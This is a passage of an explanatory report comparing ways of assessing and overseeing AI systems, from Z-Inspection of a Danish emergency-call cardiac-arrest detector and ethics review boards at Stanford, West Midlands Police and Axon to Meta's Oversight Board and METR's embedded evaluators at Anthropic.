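| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

All the differences could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, yet dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so alerts could have improved recognition by at most 9.5 points. The recognition rate was high because the trial included only calls that the program had flagged, and these were probably the easier ones. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect of the alerts between 2 points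 worse and 7 points better.

The program processed 169,049 calls and detected 85.0% of the cardiac arrests in them, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. But more than four in five of its alerts were false. In 22 calls, the dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen and still did not recognise the arrest.

The service put the program into regular use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results appeared in January 2021. Blomberg and colleagues wrote in their article that such a tool needed further consideration before it was introduced into clinical practice.

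### Who took part in the assessment

Z-Inspection has three phases. During set-up, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, choose the team and decide what the assessment will cover. In the assess phase, the team identifies concerns and compares claims about the system with evidence. In the resolve phase, it makes recommendations and, where necessary, arranges to check the system again as it changes.

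The Copenhagen team included philosophers, cardiologists and other clinicians, lawyers, social scientists, AI engineers and patient representatives. To avoid a possible conflict of interest, they left Corti out of the analysis and had no direct contact with the company. They also did not sign a confidentiality agreement with it.

The emergency service took part in the assessment. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen co-wrote both the trial report and the assessment, so people who had tested the tool also helped to judge it. Zicari and colleagues are open about this arrangement and call their work a self-assessment that independent experts conducted jointly with the system's owner.

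### From scenarios to seven requirements

The team began by writing scenarios, which are concrete accounts of who uses the system, what each person wants and what happens at each step. In the main scenario, a patient collapses, their spouse calls 112, the dispatcher asks questions and an alert appears. Going through the call raised practical questions because the caller does not know that a program is listening, the dispatcher cannot see what set off the alert, and ambulance crews have no regular way to tell the dispatcher afterwards whether the alert was right.

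On 108,607 recorded calls, Corti's program recognised cardiac arrests in a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers, but the trial did not show that the program helped dispatchers in practice. The team reproduced the trial's results from an anonymised dataset. They could not rebuild and test the program because Corti owned the model and the recordings contained personal data.

Zicari and colleagues planned a more systematic check that would link each claim to an argument and its evidence, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power, but they left it to a later paper. Many of the issues they published in 2021 are therefore questions to investigate rather than confirmed faults.

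The experts had so much to say that they feared the discussion would never end. To end it, each member described their concerns briefly in writing. Four working groups, one each on ethics, healthcare, machine learning, and law and healthcare, then separately assigned the concerns to the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group set up by the European Commission had published in 2019. The results were merged into ten issues at a workshop.

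| EU requirement | Issues the Copenhagen team listed |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Whether a dispatcher should follow the alert; whether patients should have consented to the trial |
| Technical robustness and safety | Harm from wrong alerts; possible cyberattacks; whether the authorities had assessed the tool's safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Who can see callers' personal information |
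| Transparency | The program gives no reasons for an alert |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Too few accents and languages in the training data; too little diversity in the trials |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Whether the system is useful enough to justify its cost |
| Accountability | None |

The empty row is surprising because the lawyers said a lot about accountability, none of which became one of the ten issues. Zicari and colleagues discuss who might be liable for a patient's death, and they point out that an injured person could hardly prove a defect in a program whose workings are secret.

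The list also omits a fault that the trial had revealed. The program failed to process about a quarter of calls because the servers were too small. The team could have listed this problem under the EU requirement on robustness, which includes fall-back plans.

### One concern, from remark to recommendation

In one workshop, the team heard that the program missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a strong dialect. Corti had trained it only on Danish, whereas some dispatchers also speak English or German. If dispatchers came to rely on the program, Danish speakers would benefit most.

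The team then discussed other groups. The data seemed to contain mostly older men and had no information on ethnicity. But older men have the most cardiac arrests, so the team asked whether the large share of older men in the data was really a bias.

The concern appears in the merged list as "Fairness in the Training Data", under the sub-requirement to avoid unfair bias. The team also noted a tension between fairness and accuracy, because a program can be accurate on average and still fail a minority. It recommended that the service either retrain the program on calls that better represent the whole population or warn dispatchers when a call differs from the training data, so that they would rely on their own judgement.

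Corti replied in December 2021, in a comment published with DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU’s Trustworthy AI Guidelines in Practice*. The company said that the program was for Danish only and that any correct result on an English call was due to chance. This is a good argument for the warning, because a dispatcher who hears English should know that the absence of an alert means nothing. But the concern about fairness remains, since the service has to answer those calls too.

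### What each discipline saw, and where they disagreed

The published list does not show which group raised which issue, though the subject often suggests it. Weighing the two kinds of error required medical knowledge. A missed arrest usually means death. Prolonged compressions on someone who does not need them can break ribs, although a conscious patient would probably resist. The engineers were best placed to see how little the team could learn about a program without access to its model. On the legal side, the team asked whether the program was a medical device, which would need a CE mark to show that it meets EU rules. The service told them that the program had no CE mark.

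The hardest ethical question was what should happen when a dispatcher and the program disagree. One view in the assessment is that people should stay in control, and that the program might lead a dispatcher to abandon a correct judgement. The opposing view is that the patient suffers the same harm whether a person or a program makes the mistake. If the program detects more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, more patients may die if dispatchers are allowed to ignore it. The team recorded a tension between autonomy and accuracy and did not choose a side. It made five recommendations but did not say in any of them whether a dispatcher must follow an alert.

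Figures from the trial could have made this disagreement more precise. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Fewer than one in ten of these patients usually survive, so recognising the extra arrests might have saved a handful of lives. Doctors could then have estimated the harm to other patients who would have had to wait longer for an ambulance. Some members might still have valued human control for its own sake, but they would have had a better idea of how it affected patients.

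The team also had several explanations for why the alerts made so little difference. Dispatchers might have distrusted the program, grown tired of false alarms or not noticed the display. The trial displayed about 2,600 alerts in 16 months, only two or three per dispatcher per month, so their number probably wasn't the cause. But dispatchers may well have learned that most alerts were wrong.

Zicari and colleagues describe how dispatchers helped to design the display in several workshops, but elsewhere they write that dispatchers were not involved in the system's design. Both statements could be true if dispatchers worked only on the alert, but the merged text doesn't say whether they did.

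Z-Inspection records disagreements as tensions between values and sorts them into three kinds. A "true dilemma" would arise for any AI system facing the same problem, a "dilemma in practice" comes from the features of one system, and a "false dilemma" can be resolved with a known technique. The Copenhagen team listed nine tensions and classed eight as true dilemmas, which seems too many. One of the eight is fairness against accuracy, yet the advice to broaden the training data makes sense only if the program can become fairer without becoming much less accurate.

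This record also leaves out who held which view, so a reader cannot tell whether one lawyer objected to something or half the team did. It would be more useful if it included each group's list from before the merger and showed which groups disagreed with the final wording and what evidence might change their minds.

The method helps a large group finish its assessment. *Auditing of AI* (2024) identifies the method's structured way of reaching agreement as a key feature, and Zicari and colleagues accept some loss of ethical nuance in return for a common language.

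### What the team could not establish

The team set out to assess whether the system and its use were trustworthy but did not give a yes-or-no answer. They could not find out how the program reached its predictions or whether it improved survival. The service had told them that measuring survival would take a trial at several centres or about eight years at a single centre. They reported the service's assurance that it had followed the law and advised the service to check with the authorities whether the program needed a CE mark.

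Keeping Corti at a distance helped the team stay independent but led to factual errors. Corti pointed out that the assessment had confused the component that turns speech into text with another that helps correct spelling. The assessment had also cited a research paper as a description of the cardiac arrest program, when the paper was about a tool that locates questions in a recording. Corti could have corrected these points in a draft without having any say in the conclusions.

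In its own comment, Corti claimed that the program had worked better in the trial than on recorded calls, but Blomberg and colleagues considered the results similar. The program detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests in the trial and 84.1% in the earlier study. Corti conceded that nobody had properly tested whether dispatchers would respond to the alerts.

Neither the assessment nor Corti's comment reports any change to the program or its use as a result of the recommendations. Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make an organisation follow their advice, but they argue that organisations volunteer for an assessment and so tend to be open to change. That may be true, but an organisation with something to hide can decline to be assessed. A hospital committee that controls whether a tool goes into use depends less on goodwill.

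### How well the method holds up

An assessment can take most of a year. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (van Vledder, Vetter and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with the Dutch province of Friesland that ran from May 2022 to January 2023 and covered one program, which maps heathland from satellite images. The Copenhagen team did not publish its total hours. If thirty people gave only twenty hours each, the total would be 600, about five times as many as Stanford's auditors spent on two models. The method therefore takes too much time to use on every tool in a hospital and makes more sense for a few systems with serious consequences.

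Most of the Copenhagen authors reported no funding for the work, so the owner could not influence them by paying them. But unpaid experts have other jobs and probably could not return every time a developer updates its software. The team also depended on the service for interviews and trial data.

Z-Inspection has no pass mark and does not lead to a certificate, so readers may misunderstand its findings. The Copenhagen team wrote that the program "may suffer" from security weaknesses. DataEthics.eu summarised this as a statement that the data was not adequately protected, which the team had not established.

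Supporters of the method see the lack of a pass mark as a strength. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) praises the method for resisting simplification and suggests that such assessments can prepare an organisation for its formal duties under the EU's AI Act. Zicari and colleagues argue that an assessment should also examine whether the definition of trustworthiness matches what the affected people expect, which a score based on that definition could not show. This is a good reason not to reduce the findings to a number, but it does not explain why the team could not tell the service which issues to resolve before it continued using the program.

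It is also unclear whether a second team would reach the same findings. Zicari and colleagues write that the choice of experts has significant ethical implications, so different experts might well raise different issues. The four working groups met separately, a sensible precaution against one opinion swaying everyone. Because they all sorted concerns under the same seven headings, it was also possible to measure how far they agreed, but the team published only the merged list. Comparing the four lists would be an easy first test, and having two separate teams assess the same system would be a better one.

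Much of the published experience with the method comes from people who use it, including Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*. They know the method well but are not the best people to establish whether it works.

### A genetic risk tool in Seoul

Z-Inspection remains in use, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) includes it in a review of evaluation methods. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) applied it to XPRS, a program from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. The risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and XPRS shows which genes and variants contributed most. XPRS was still a prototype, so the team could influence its design before any clinic used it.

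Three groups, covering ethics and law, healthcare, and AI technology, drafted their reports separately, then commented on each other's drafts before finishing their own. This order lets members form their first opinions independently while still allowing a doctor to correct an engineer. The team also tried the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights and examined Korean law, but did not give legal advice.

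Unlike in Copenhagen, the developers took part in the assessment. They explained the program's purpose and design at the healthcare group's early meetings, and the group later met without them to agree on its findings. Their participation reduces the risk of factual errors, but several authors, including Zicari, belonged to the same graduate school as the developers, which makes the assessment less independent.

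The technology group judged that XPRS was not yet ready for clinical use, a clearer answer than the Copenhagen team gave. The healthcare group found that nobody had defined who would use the program, when in a patient's care they would use it, and for which decisions. It also warned that a correct explanation in terms of genes could still be useless to a busy doctor or alarm a patient. Adding detail would make the program more transparent but harder to use.

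Both groups wanted a warning when a patient differed from the people in the training data, especially if the patient's ancestry was not Korean or Japanese. The Copenhagen team had made a similar recommendation for callers who did not speak Danish. The problem may be common in medical AI, but six people worked on both assessments and may have known to look for it.

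## Review boards with different powers: Stanford, West Midlands Police and Axon

The teams in Copenhagen and Seoul each formed to assess one system. A review board is a standing group that examines many proposed or deployed systems, so it can apply lessons from one to the next. Stanford University, West Midlands Police in England and Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, each had such a board, with members from several fields. The boards differed mainly in what happened after they gave their view. Stanford researchers could not receive their grants until they had dealt with the board's questions. West Midlands Police could reject its committee's advice, but the public could read most of the committee's papers online. Axon could also reject its board's advice, and in 2022 it announced a plan for armed drones that the board had not reviewed.

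### Stanford's condition on research money

American universities have institutional review boards to protect research participants. Federal rules tell these boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and many boards decline to review AI research that does not directly involve people. A team could therefore build a government surveillance tool without any ethical review. In 2020, Stanford introduced a second process, the Ethics and Society Review, to cover risks to society. In *ESR*, its designers, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), describe its first year.

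They attached the review to grants because Stanford's AI researchers seldom need a review board's permission but often need money. Another reason is that a review before funding can still change a project's data and model. Some AI conferences check papers for ethical problems, but by then researchers have usually chosen their data and built their model. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference rejected one paper and accepted several others conditionally on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

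The process had five steps:

1. Researchers attached a statement of at least a page to their grant proposal. They described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explained what they would do to reduce them.
2. The funder, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), judged the scientific merit of the proposals and passed on those it wanted to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They wrote comments and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers saw the comments but not the rating.
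4. The panel met to discuss the proposals that caused most concern and decided which researchers had to respond.
5. Those researchers replied in writing or met one of the panel's chairs, more than once if necessary. The panel then made a recommendation to HAI, which kept the final decision.

In early statements, researchers often named a risk and argued that it was unlikely, so the designers began to require a plan for reducing each risk.

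The panel members were Stanford academics from nine departments: anthropology, communication, computer science, history, management science and engineering, medicine, philosophy, political science and sociology. None represented the communities the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. The members had to agree on what counted as an ethical problem. Sociologists, for example, may consider a poor research method unethical because wrong conclusions can mislead policymakers. Panel members also differed on how strict to be, and at least one wanted to veto several projects.

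In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It required a response on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals. Three proposals went through several rounds, and the panel eventually supported all 41.

This result could mean that the panel improved every weak proposal or that it accepted weak promises, and the published cases include examples of both. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel noticed that a tutor trained to keep students engaged might focus on those who were easy to engage and neglect those likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to test the system with diverse groups, consult experts on educational equity and design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work. It recognised that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but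 its first reply to the panel covered only how the researchers would protect their data. The panel recommended the project after the team promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper it published, although employers who buy the technology would not have to read those papers.

For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised at least one risk that the researchers had missed. The table shows how many of these proposals involved each main kind of risk.

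| Kind of risk | Raised in researchers' statements | Raised by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data or participants do not represent the people affected | 18 | 6 |
| Too few of the people affected have a part in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Others misuse the technology | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Errors by the tool or its users | 2 | 4 |

Researchers thought most often about gaps in their data, while the panel more often asked which groups would suffer. The panel found a new risk in 26 proposals but let 18 of them through without requiring a response. The researchers on those 18 received a warning but had no duty to act on it.

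### What researchers said about the review

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their project. The figure was 67% among those who had to respond to the panel, but this group came from at most ten projects. All of the researchers who answered were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those who did not have to respond to the panel would do so only if required.

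The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, four named something they had changed, and only two described significant changes. One engineer said the team might make privacy its main research question. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data the panel was concerned about.

The gap between 58% and four in 16 probably arises because "influenced" can mean many things. One engineer described a team that spent two hours thinking of ways its own technology could do harm, so that it would not be embarrassed in front of the panel. The team benefited from knowing that a panel would read its statement, rather than from anything the panel wrote.

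Self-reports cannot show how much of the effect was due to the review. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied for the grant because it included an ethics process. The researchers also had reason to be polite, since they might want another grant from the same programme. Bernstein and colleagues were studying a process they had created, though they used interviewers from outside the review and the funding programme, and a co-author who was a dean did not analyse the responses. A peer-reviewed version, *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), appeared that December. A stronger study would compare the original proposals with the finished projects, or give the same proposals to two separate panels. The first year's ratings suggest that two panels would be about equally concerned, but they don't show whether the panels would raise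 the same issues.

Researchers also wanted more help with decisions. One medical researcher said the panel raised issues but did not help to judge whether a project's benefits outweighed them. Another said an institutional review board would be in trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments, but the new panel faced no such consequences, so it was unclear how much authority it should have. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that if the panel passes a project that later causes harm, it might publish a short acknowledgement and reflect on how to do better. Survey respondents nevertheless tended to support giving the panel the power to reject proposals, and none disagreed more than slightly. Several interviewees wanted rejection to be a last resort, for researchers who refused to engage with the panel.

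### The Stanford review since 2021

The review continued after its trial. In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that it had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million in research funding. Bias was a risk in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers have also asked the board to review projects outside the grant process.

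One project in the submission shows how such a board can help when nobody yet knows how to manage a risk. Researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the board asked for stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They returned to the board voluntarily, and it began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Unlike a one-off assessment, the board could pass this lesson on to the next applicant.

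Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals with an August 2026 deadline, still requires a one-page ethics statement. It offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and lists the ethics review's recommendations among seven selection criteria, without specifying their weight. One engineer interviewed for the first study had worried about this kind of selection, in which funders would combine scientific merit and social benefit into a single score.

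Checking whether researchers keep their promises is harder than getting researchers to make them. In 2021, the designers planned to ask about each project's ethics statement in the annual reports that researchers send to the funder. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not list the commitments researchers made to the panel. The panel also reads a plan, usually before there is a system to test, so it can easily have a team choose better data but cannot know whether the finished system will behave as the team expects. Someone else has to judge that after the grant has ended.

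### West Midlands Police and its data ethics committee

West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018. Its data scientists build models that find crime hotspots, identify people involved in criminal networks and estimate who is likely to offend again. In 2019, the Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, created a data ethics committee to advise the lab. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first specialist committee of its kind in UK policing.

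Marion Oswald, the study's lead author, was examining a committee she has chaired since it began. To limit conflicts of interest, researchers who already knew a possible participant could pass that person's details to a colleague. The team interviewed ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten representatives of community groups.

The committee includes lay members, representatives of the police and the commissioner, and academics in fields such as law, computer science, safeguarding and philosophy. It meets every three months. The lab sends papers in advance and presents its projects, sometimes with a senior officer to explain how the police would use them. After an open discussion, the committee can ask for more information or recommend that the force approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. If a tool is already in use, the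 committee can advise the force to continue or change course.

The Chief Constable makes the final decision, and the committee has no budget or powers of its own. It relies partly on publicity to put pressure on the force. Its meetings are private, but most of its papers and minutes are on the commissioner's website, except for sensitive material. A journalist or local councillor who reads them can find out what the committee asked about a tool and put the same question to the force.

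### What the committee asked and what it did not see

The committee regularly asked about privacy, anonymity, the quality of the lab's data, and whether a tool would affect some groups more than others. Members also questioned whether the police should store data "just in case" it became useful. A police interviewee explained why even accurate data can be a problem. Stop-and-search records may contain no errors, but if officers stop one group disproportionately often, a model trained on the records will learn that pattern.

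Some interviewees thought the committee focused too much on privacy and discrimination. One person from the police side wanted it to consider more how a tool could prevent harm, because people also have a right to protection from violence. A committee member thought it gave too little attention to what would happen if a model was wrong or officers used it badly.

The lab's data scientists could not always answer such questions because they did not control how officers used their tools. One of them described the final use as police "business as usual" and thought the committee was straying beyond the project. A police interviewee suggested that the committee spend less time on technical methods and more time questioning the officers who had asked for the tool. Oswald and colleagues agreed that officers could best explain why they needed a tool, but were surprised that the lab might not know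 its purpose. Data scientists need this information to design a model, and the force needs it to comply with data protection and human rights law.

The most serious gap was in oversight after launch. Interviewees said that projects did not return to the committee once the police had started using them, and there was no clear procedure to bring them back. The committee's terms allow it to recommend changing or stopping a tool because of its results, but it can do so only if it learns them. A checkpoint for tools already in use, like the one at Duke Health, would suit the police better than an open invitation to report back.

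Nearly everyone interviewed agreed that the committee provided meaningful scrutiny. One person from the lab said it raised questions the staff had not thought of. The effect of its advice on what the police used is harder to establish. Researchers tried to compare the design of six projects with the committee's recommendations, but only three had a working display for officers. Two of these were live, one of them in a trial version. The force kept the other live one confidential, so the researchers looked at a different tool, for planning around seasonal changes in crime.

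That sample is too small to show how often the force followed the advice. Counting recommendations in the minutes would not show this either, because the lab abandons some projects over technical limits and may drop a tool the committee opposed for that reason alone. The force may also accept ten minor amendments and ignore a major one. A useful record would list each recommendation, the force's reply and what officers eventually used.

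The University of Northampton's *Northampton researchers help set the course for ethical use of artificial intelligence* reports the study's main finding, that the committee supported policing and did not impede it. Assistant Chief Constable Matt Welsted called the study's recommendations "invaluable". The finding may reassure police leaders in other areas, but a force that ignored its committee's advice could also say the committee had not impeded it.

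Oswald and colleagues conclude that a committee like this can succeed only if the Chief Constable and the commissioner visibly support it, officers explain how they will use the results, and it has a clear place in the force's oversight system. Oswald (2023) had similarly argued to the UK government, on the committee's behalf, that review should be part of how public bodies develop or buy technology and should have enough resources and support from senior leaders. She also wanted a regular process for sharing lessons with regulators and suppliers, because several forces may buy the same tool.

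### Expert interviews or panels of peers

The committee's rules call for members who live in the West Midlands, but a few residents cannot speak for everyone the police serve. One member said the committee tried hard to consider the public's view but some voices were missing. This raises the question of whether specialists should judge trustworthiness at all, or whether people without technical training should have an equal part.

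In a 2025 opinion column in *Nature*, Vinay Chaudhri proposed a "Sunstein test", in which an expert interviews an AI model to find out how well it understands a subject. A reply in *Nature* the same year, excerpted in Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness*, accepts that the test is a good check of technical proficiency. But it warns against "anointing a select group of elites" to judge whether a tool can be trusted, because AI systems already reflect the goals of the few people who build and control them.

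The two proposals partly address different questions. An experienced detective could interview a model about burglary and discover that its account of how burglars choose houses is wrong, which a panel of residents would probably miss. But the detective's expertise does not settle whether the police should visit people because a model rates them as likely to offend. Residents may know more about how such a visit affects a family's standing with its neighbours, and they have to live with the consequences.

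The West Midlands interviews provide some evidence that outsiders contribute to a review board. A community representative said that police use of AI treats everyone as a suspect, so that people are no longer innocent until proven guilty. Raising this concern did not require understanding the model. One committee member said that the presumption of innocence came up in discussions from time to time, but another said that people did not normally mention the right to a fair trial.

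Lay members can still have little influence. If they receive technical papers a few days before a meeting with professors who have read dozens of such papers, they may simply agree. Oswald and colleagues recommend giving members time to understand the technical and legal side of the work. It would also help to decide in advance who answers which questions. Specialists could determine how often a model is wrong and for which groups, and a wider panel could decide whether that error rate is acceptable for the proposed use. The two groups would need to talk to each other, because residents may want to know about errors the specialists have not measured.

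Neither an interview nor a panel replaces tests of how an agent acts, as opposed to what it knows.

### Axon's board and the armed drones

Axon's AI ethics board had about a dozen members and could only advise. For several years it seemed to have some influence. The members who resigned listed its successes in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data, supported legislation to control licence plate readers, and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. On other occasions, the company had rejected the board's advice.

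In spring 2022, the board considered a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Police would use the drones only where one might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. It also described the controls a responsible trial would need, knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, and it began to prepare a public report.

On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance, surround those places with cameras that streamed live video, and use AI to analyse the footage. Board members had begged the company to hold back. They had never reviewed this version, although Axon had committed to consulting them.

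Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, believed that the drones could incapacitate an attacker within seconds. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), he compared them to the sprinklers that limit a fire before firefighters arrive. AI News (2022) quotes his complaint that people "get stuck in fruitless debates" after shootings. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) also quotes the announcement, in which he called for a public discussion of how to introduce the drones ethically. His argument is a reason to act quickly, but the board had been preparing a report that could have informed that discussion.

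Nine members resigned on 6 June. They objected that constant surveillance would harm communities that the police already watched too closely, and that the drones had no realistic chance of preventing mass shootings. They also objected that Axon had bypassed them. Only eight people had voted against the earlier trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it and must have resigned over the larger plan, the broken commitment or both.

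Axon halted the project the same day. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith said the announcement had been meant to start a conversation and the reaction had given the company a better understanding of the issues. The resignations probably contributed to the decision, but the plan had also attracted wider criticism. Axon described the halt as a pause, and The Markup reported in 2023 that the company had since bought a maker of military drones.

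Resigning gave the members more influence over the project than their vote had. But they could do it only once, and they lost their inside view of the company's plans. The nine wrote that being on the board had let them see what police suppliers were thinking of building and warn the public and legislators. A threat to resign is also less effective against a company that expects to lose little business from bad publicity.

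Axon did not ask the board to vote on the school plan, so no voting rule would have helped. The company decided which proposals the board reviewed and when. Stanford's funder has less freedom to do this, because every grant proposal has to include an ethics statement. An adviser to a company can get similar protection if the rules list the kinds of products the board must review and forbid any announcement until the board has reported.

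### Meta's Oversight Board as a model for AI companies

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, have argued that outside reviewers should have more than advisory power. Meta launched the board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) responds to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for both legislation and self-governance by AI companies. They propose that companies create independent bodies that make some binding decisions and publish their reasons.

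Their proposal deals with several weaknesses at West Midlands Police and Axon. The company would provide funding that it could not take back, so it could not punish an unwelcome decision. Members would serve fixed terms and could lose their seats only for good cause. They would come from different parts of the world and judge the company against standards that it could not change for convenience, such as international human rights law. The company would have to respond publicly to every decision and recommendation, including those it was free to reject. Such responses would have made it much easier to find out what West Midlands Police did with its committee's advice.

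Yoshino and Lemos apply their standards to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board. They consider it an important innovation but criticise its secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it using powers that few people understand. A body can therefore have considerable formal power without giving outsiders much reason to rely on it.

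The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions on whether content should stay up or come down, and Meta has to follow them. It has also made over 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted about 75% in whole or in part, by the board's own count. That figure does not distinguish a small change in wording from an expensive change in policy, and the board has an interest in its own success. Yoshino and Lemos also recommend the kind of institution they belong to. They acknowledge that their board is far from perfect and that moderating content differs from governing AI, but they think the problem of constraining a powerful company is fundamentally the same.

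The comparison with Meta's Oversight Board is weakest for high-stakes decisions, such as delaying an AI model. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular content but may reject its advice on general policies. Delaying a model would be closer to changing a policy than to removing a post, because it would affect all the model's users and possibly much of the company's income. The board's record is therefore little evidence of whether a company would accept a binding decision of that size.

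The evidence is also harder to judge. Board members can read a disputed post and learn about its context from people who know the language and country. To decide whether an agent might attack other computers, a board of lawyers, journalists and human rights experts would need evaluators with access to the system and a way to judge the evaluators' work. If the board relied entirely on tests that the company had selected, its decisions would be based on the company's view of the risk, even though the board was formally independent.

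Human rights law may help a board decide whether an AI system threatens privacy or discriminates, but it does not specify how small the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack has to be. Members would need a more precise safety standard to avoid deciding each case on instinct. Publishing a detailed explanation of why a model is dangerous may also help someone misuse it. The board could publish its decision at once and withhold technical details until the company had fixed the problem, but outsiders would have to trust the board until then.

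Mistakes are also more serious. Meta can usually restore a post it wrongly removed, although the delay may matter during an election or a war. A company cannot recall a model that users have already downloaded, and an attack by an agent may do irreversible damage. Blocking a safe model also does harm, since people lose its benefits and a competitor may release a model built with less care. A board that took months over each case would often reach its decision after the company had replaced the model.

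These objections count mainly against giving a general board the sole power to approve AI models. They are much weaker against secure funding, fixed terms and a duty to respond in public, because none of these requires the board to settle a technical question. Even if the board's decisions were binding, the rules would have to state which systems the company must submit and when. Axon's board, for example, could have had a veto over every proposal it received and still have learned of the school drones too late.

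## Outside evaluators with employee-level access at Anthropic

Axon's ethics board could judge only the plans that Axon showed it. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer's company with access to its internal systems, and so is more likely to notice what the company does not volunteer. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six METR employees about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, but the announced terms do not give them the power to block or delay a model.

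### From a pledge to an agreement

METR was already familiar with Anthropic, having published reviews of three of its risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. In the last review, it examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 automated research and development. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic expected to make. Outside comments can evidently improve a company's argument, but a reviewer who starts from the company's document may never learn what that document omits.

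In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains the reasoning. Evaluators inside the company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees. They can then check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

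OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* summarises it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The commitment is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. It also seems to commit them to less than Amodei and Altman had pledged. In November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four evaluators and presented these agreements as fulfilling the accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good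 Evaluators*, found that claim plausible but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

Anthropic said on 18 September that it was in talks with METR, and it announced terms on 15 October. The main obstacle was publication. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

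### What METR's team can see and publish

Anthropic has given the six METR employees laptops, space in its offices, and access to internal tools and systems. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. This encouragement is weaker than a right to private interviews, because an employee who doubts a manager's decision may say less if the manager can find out about the conversation.

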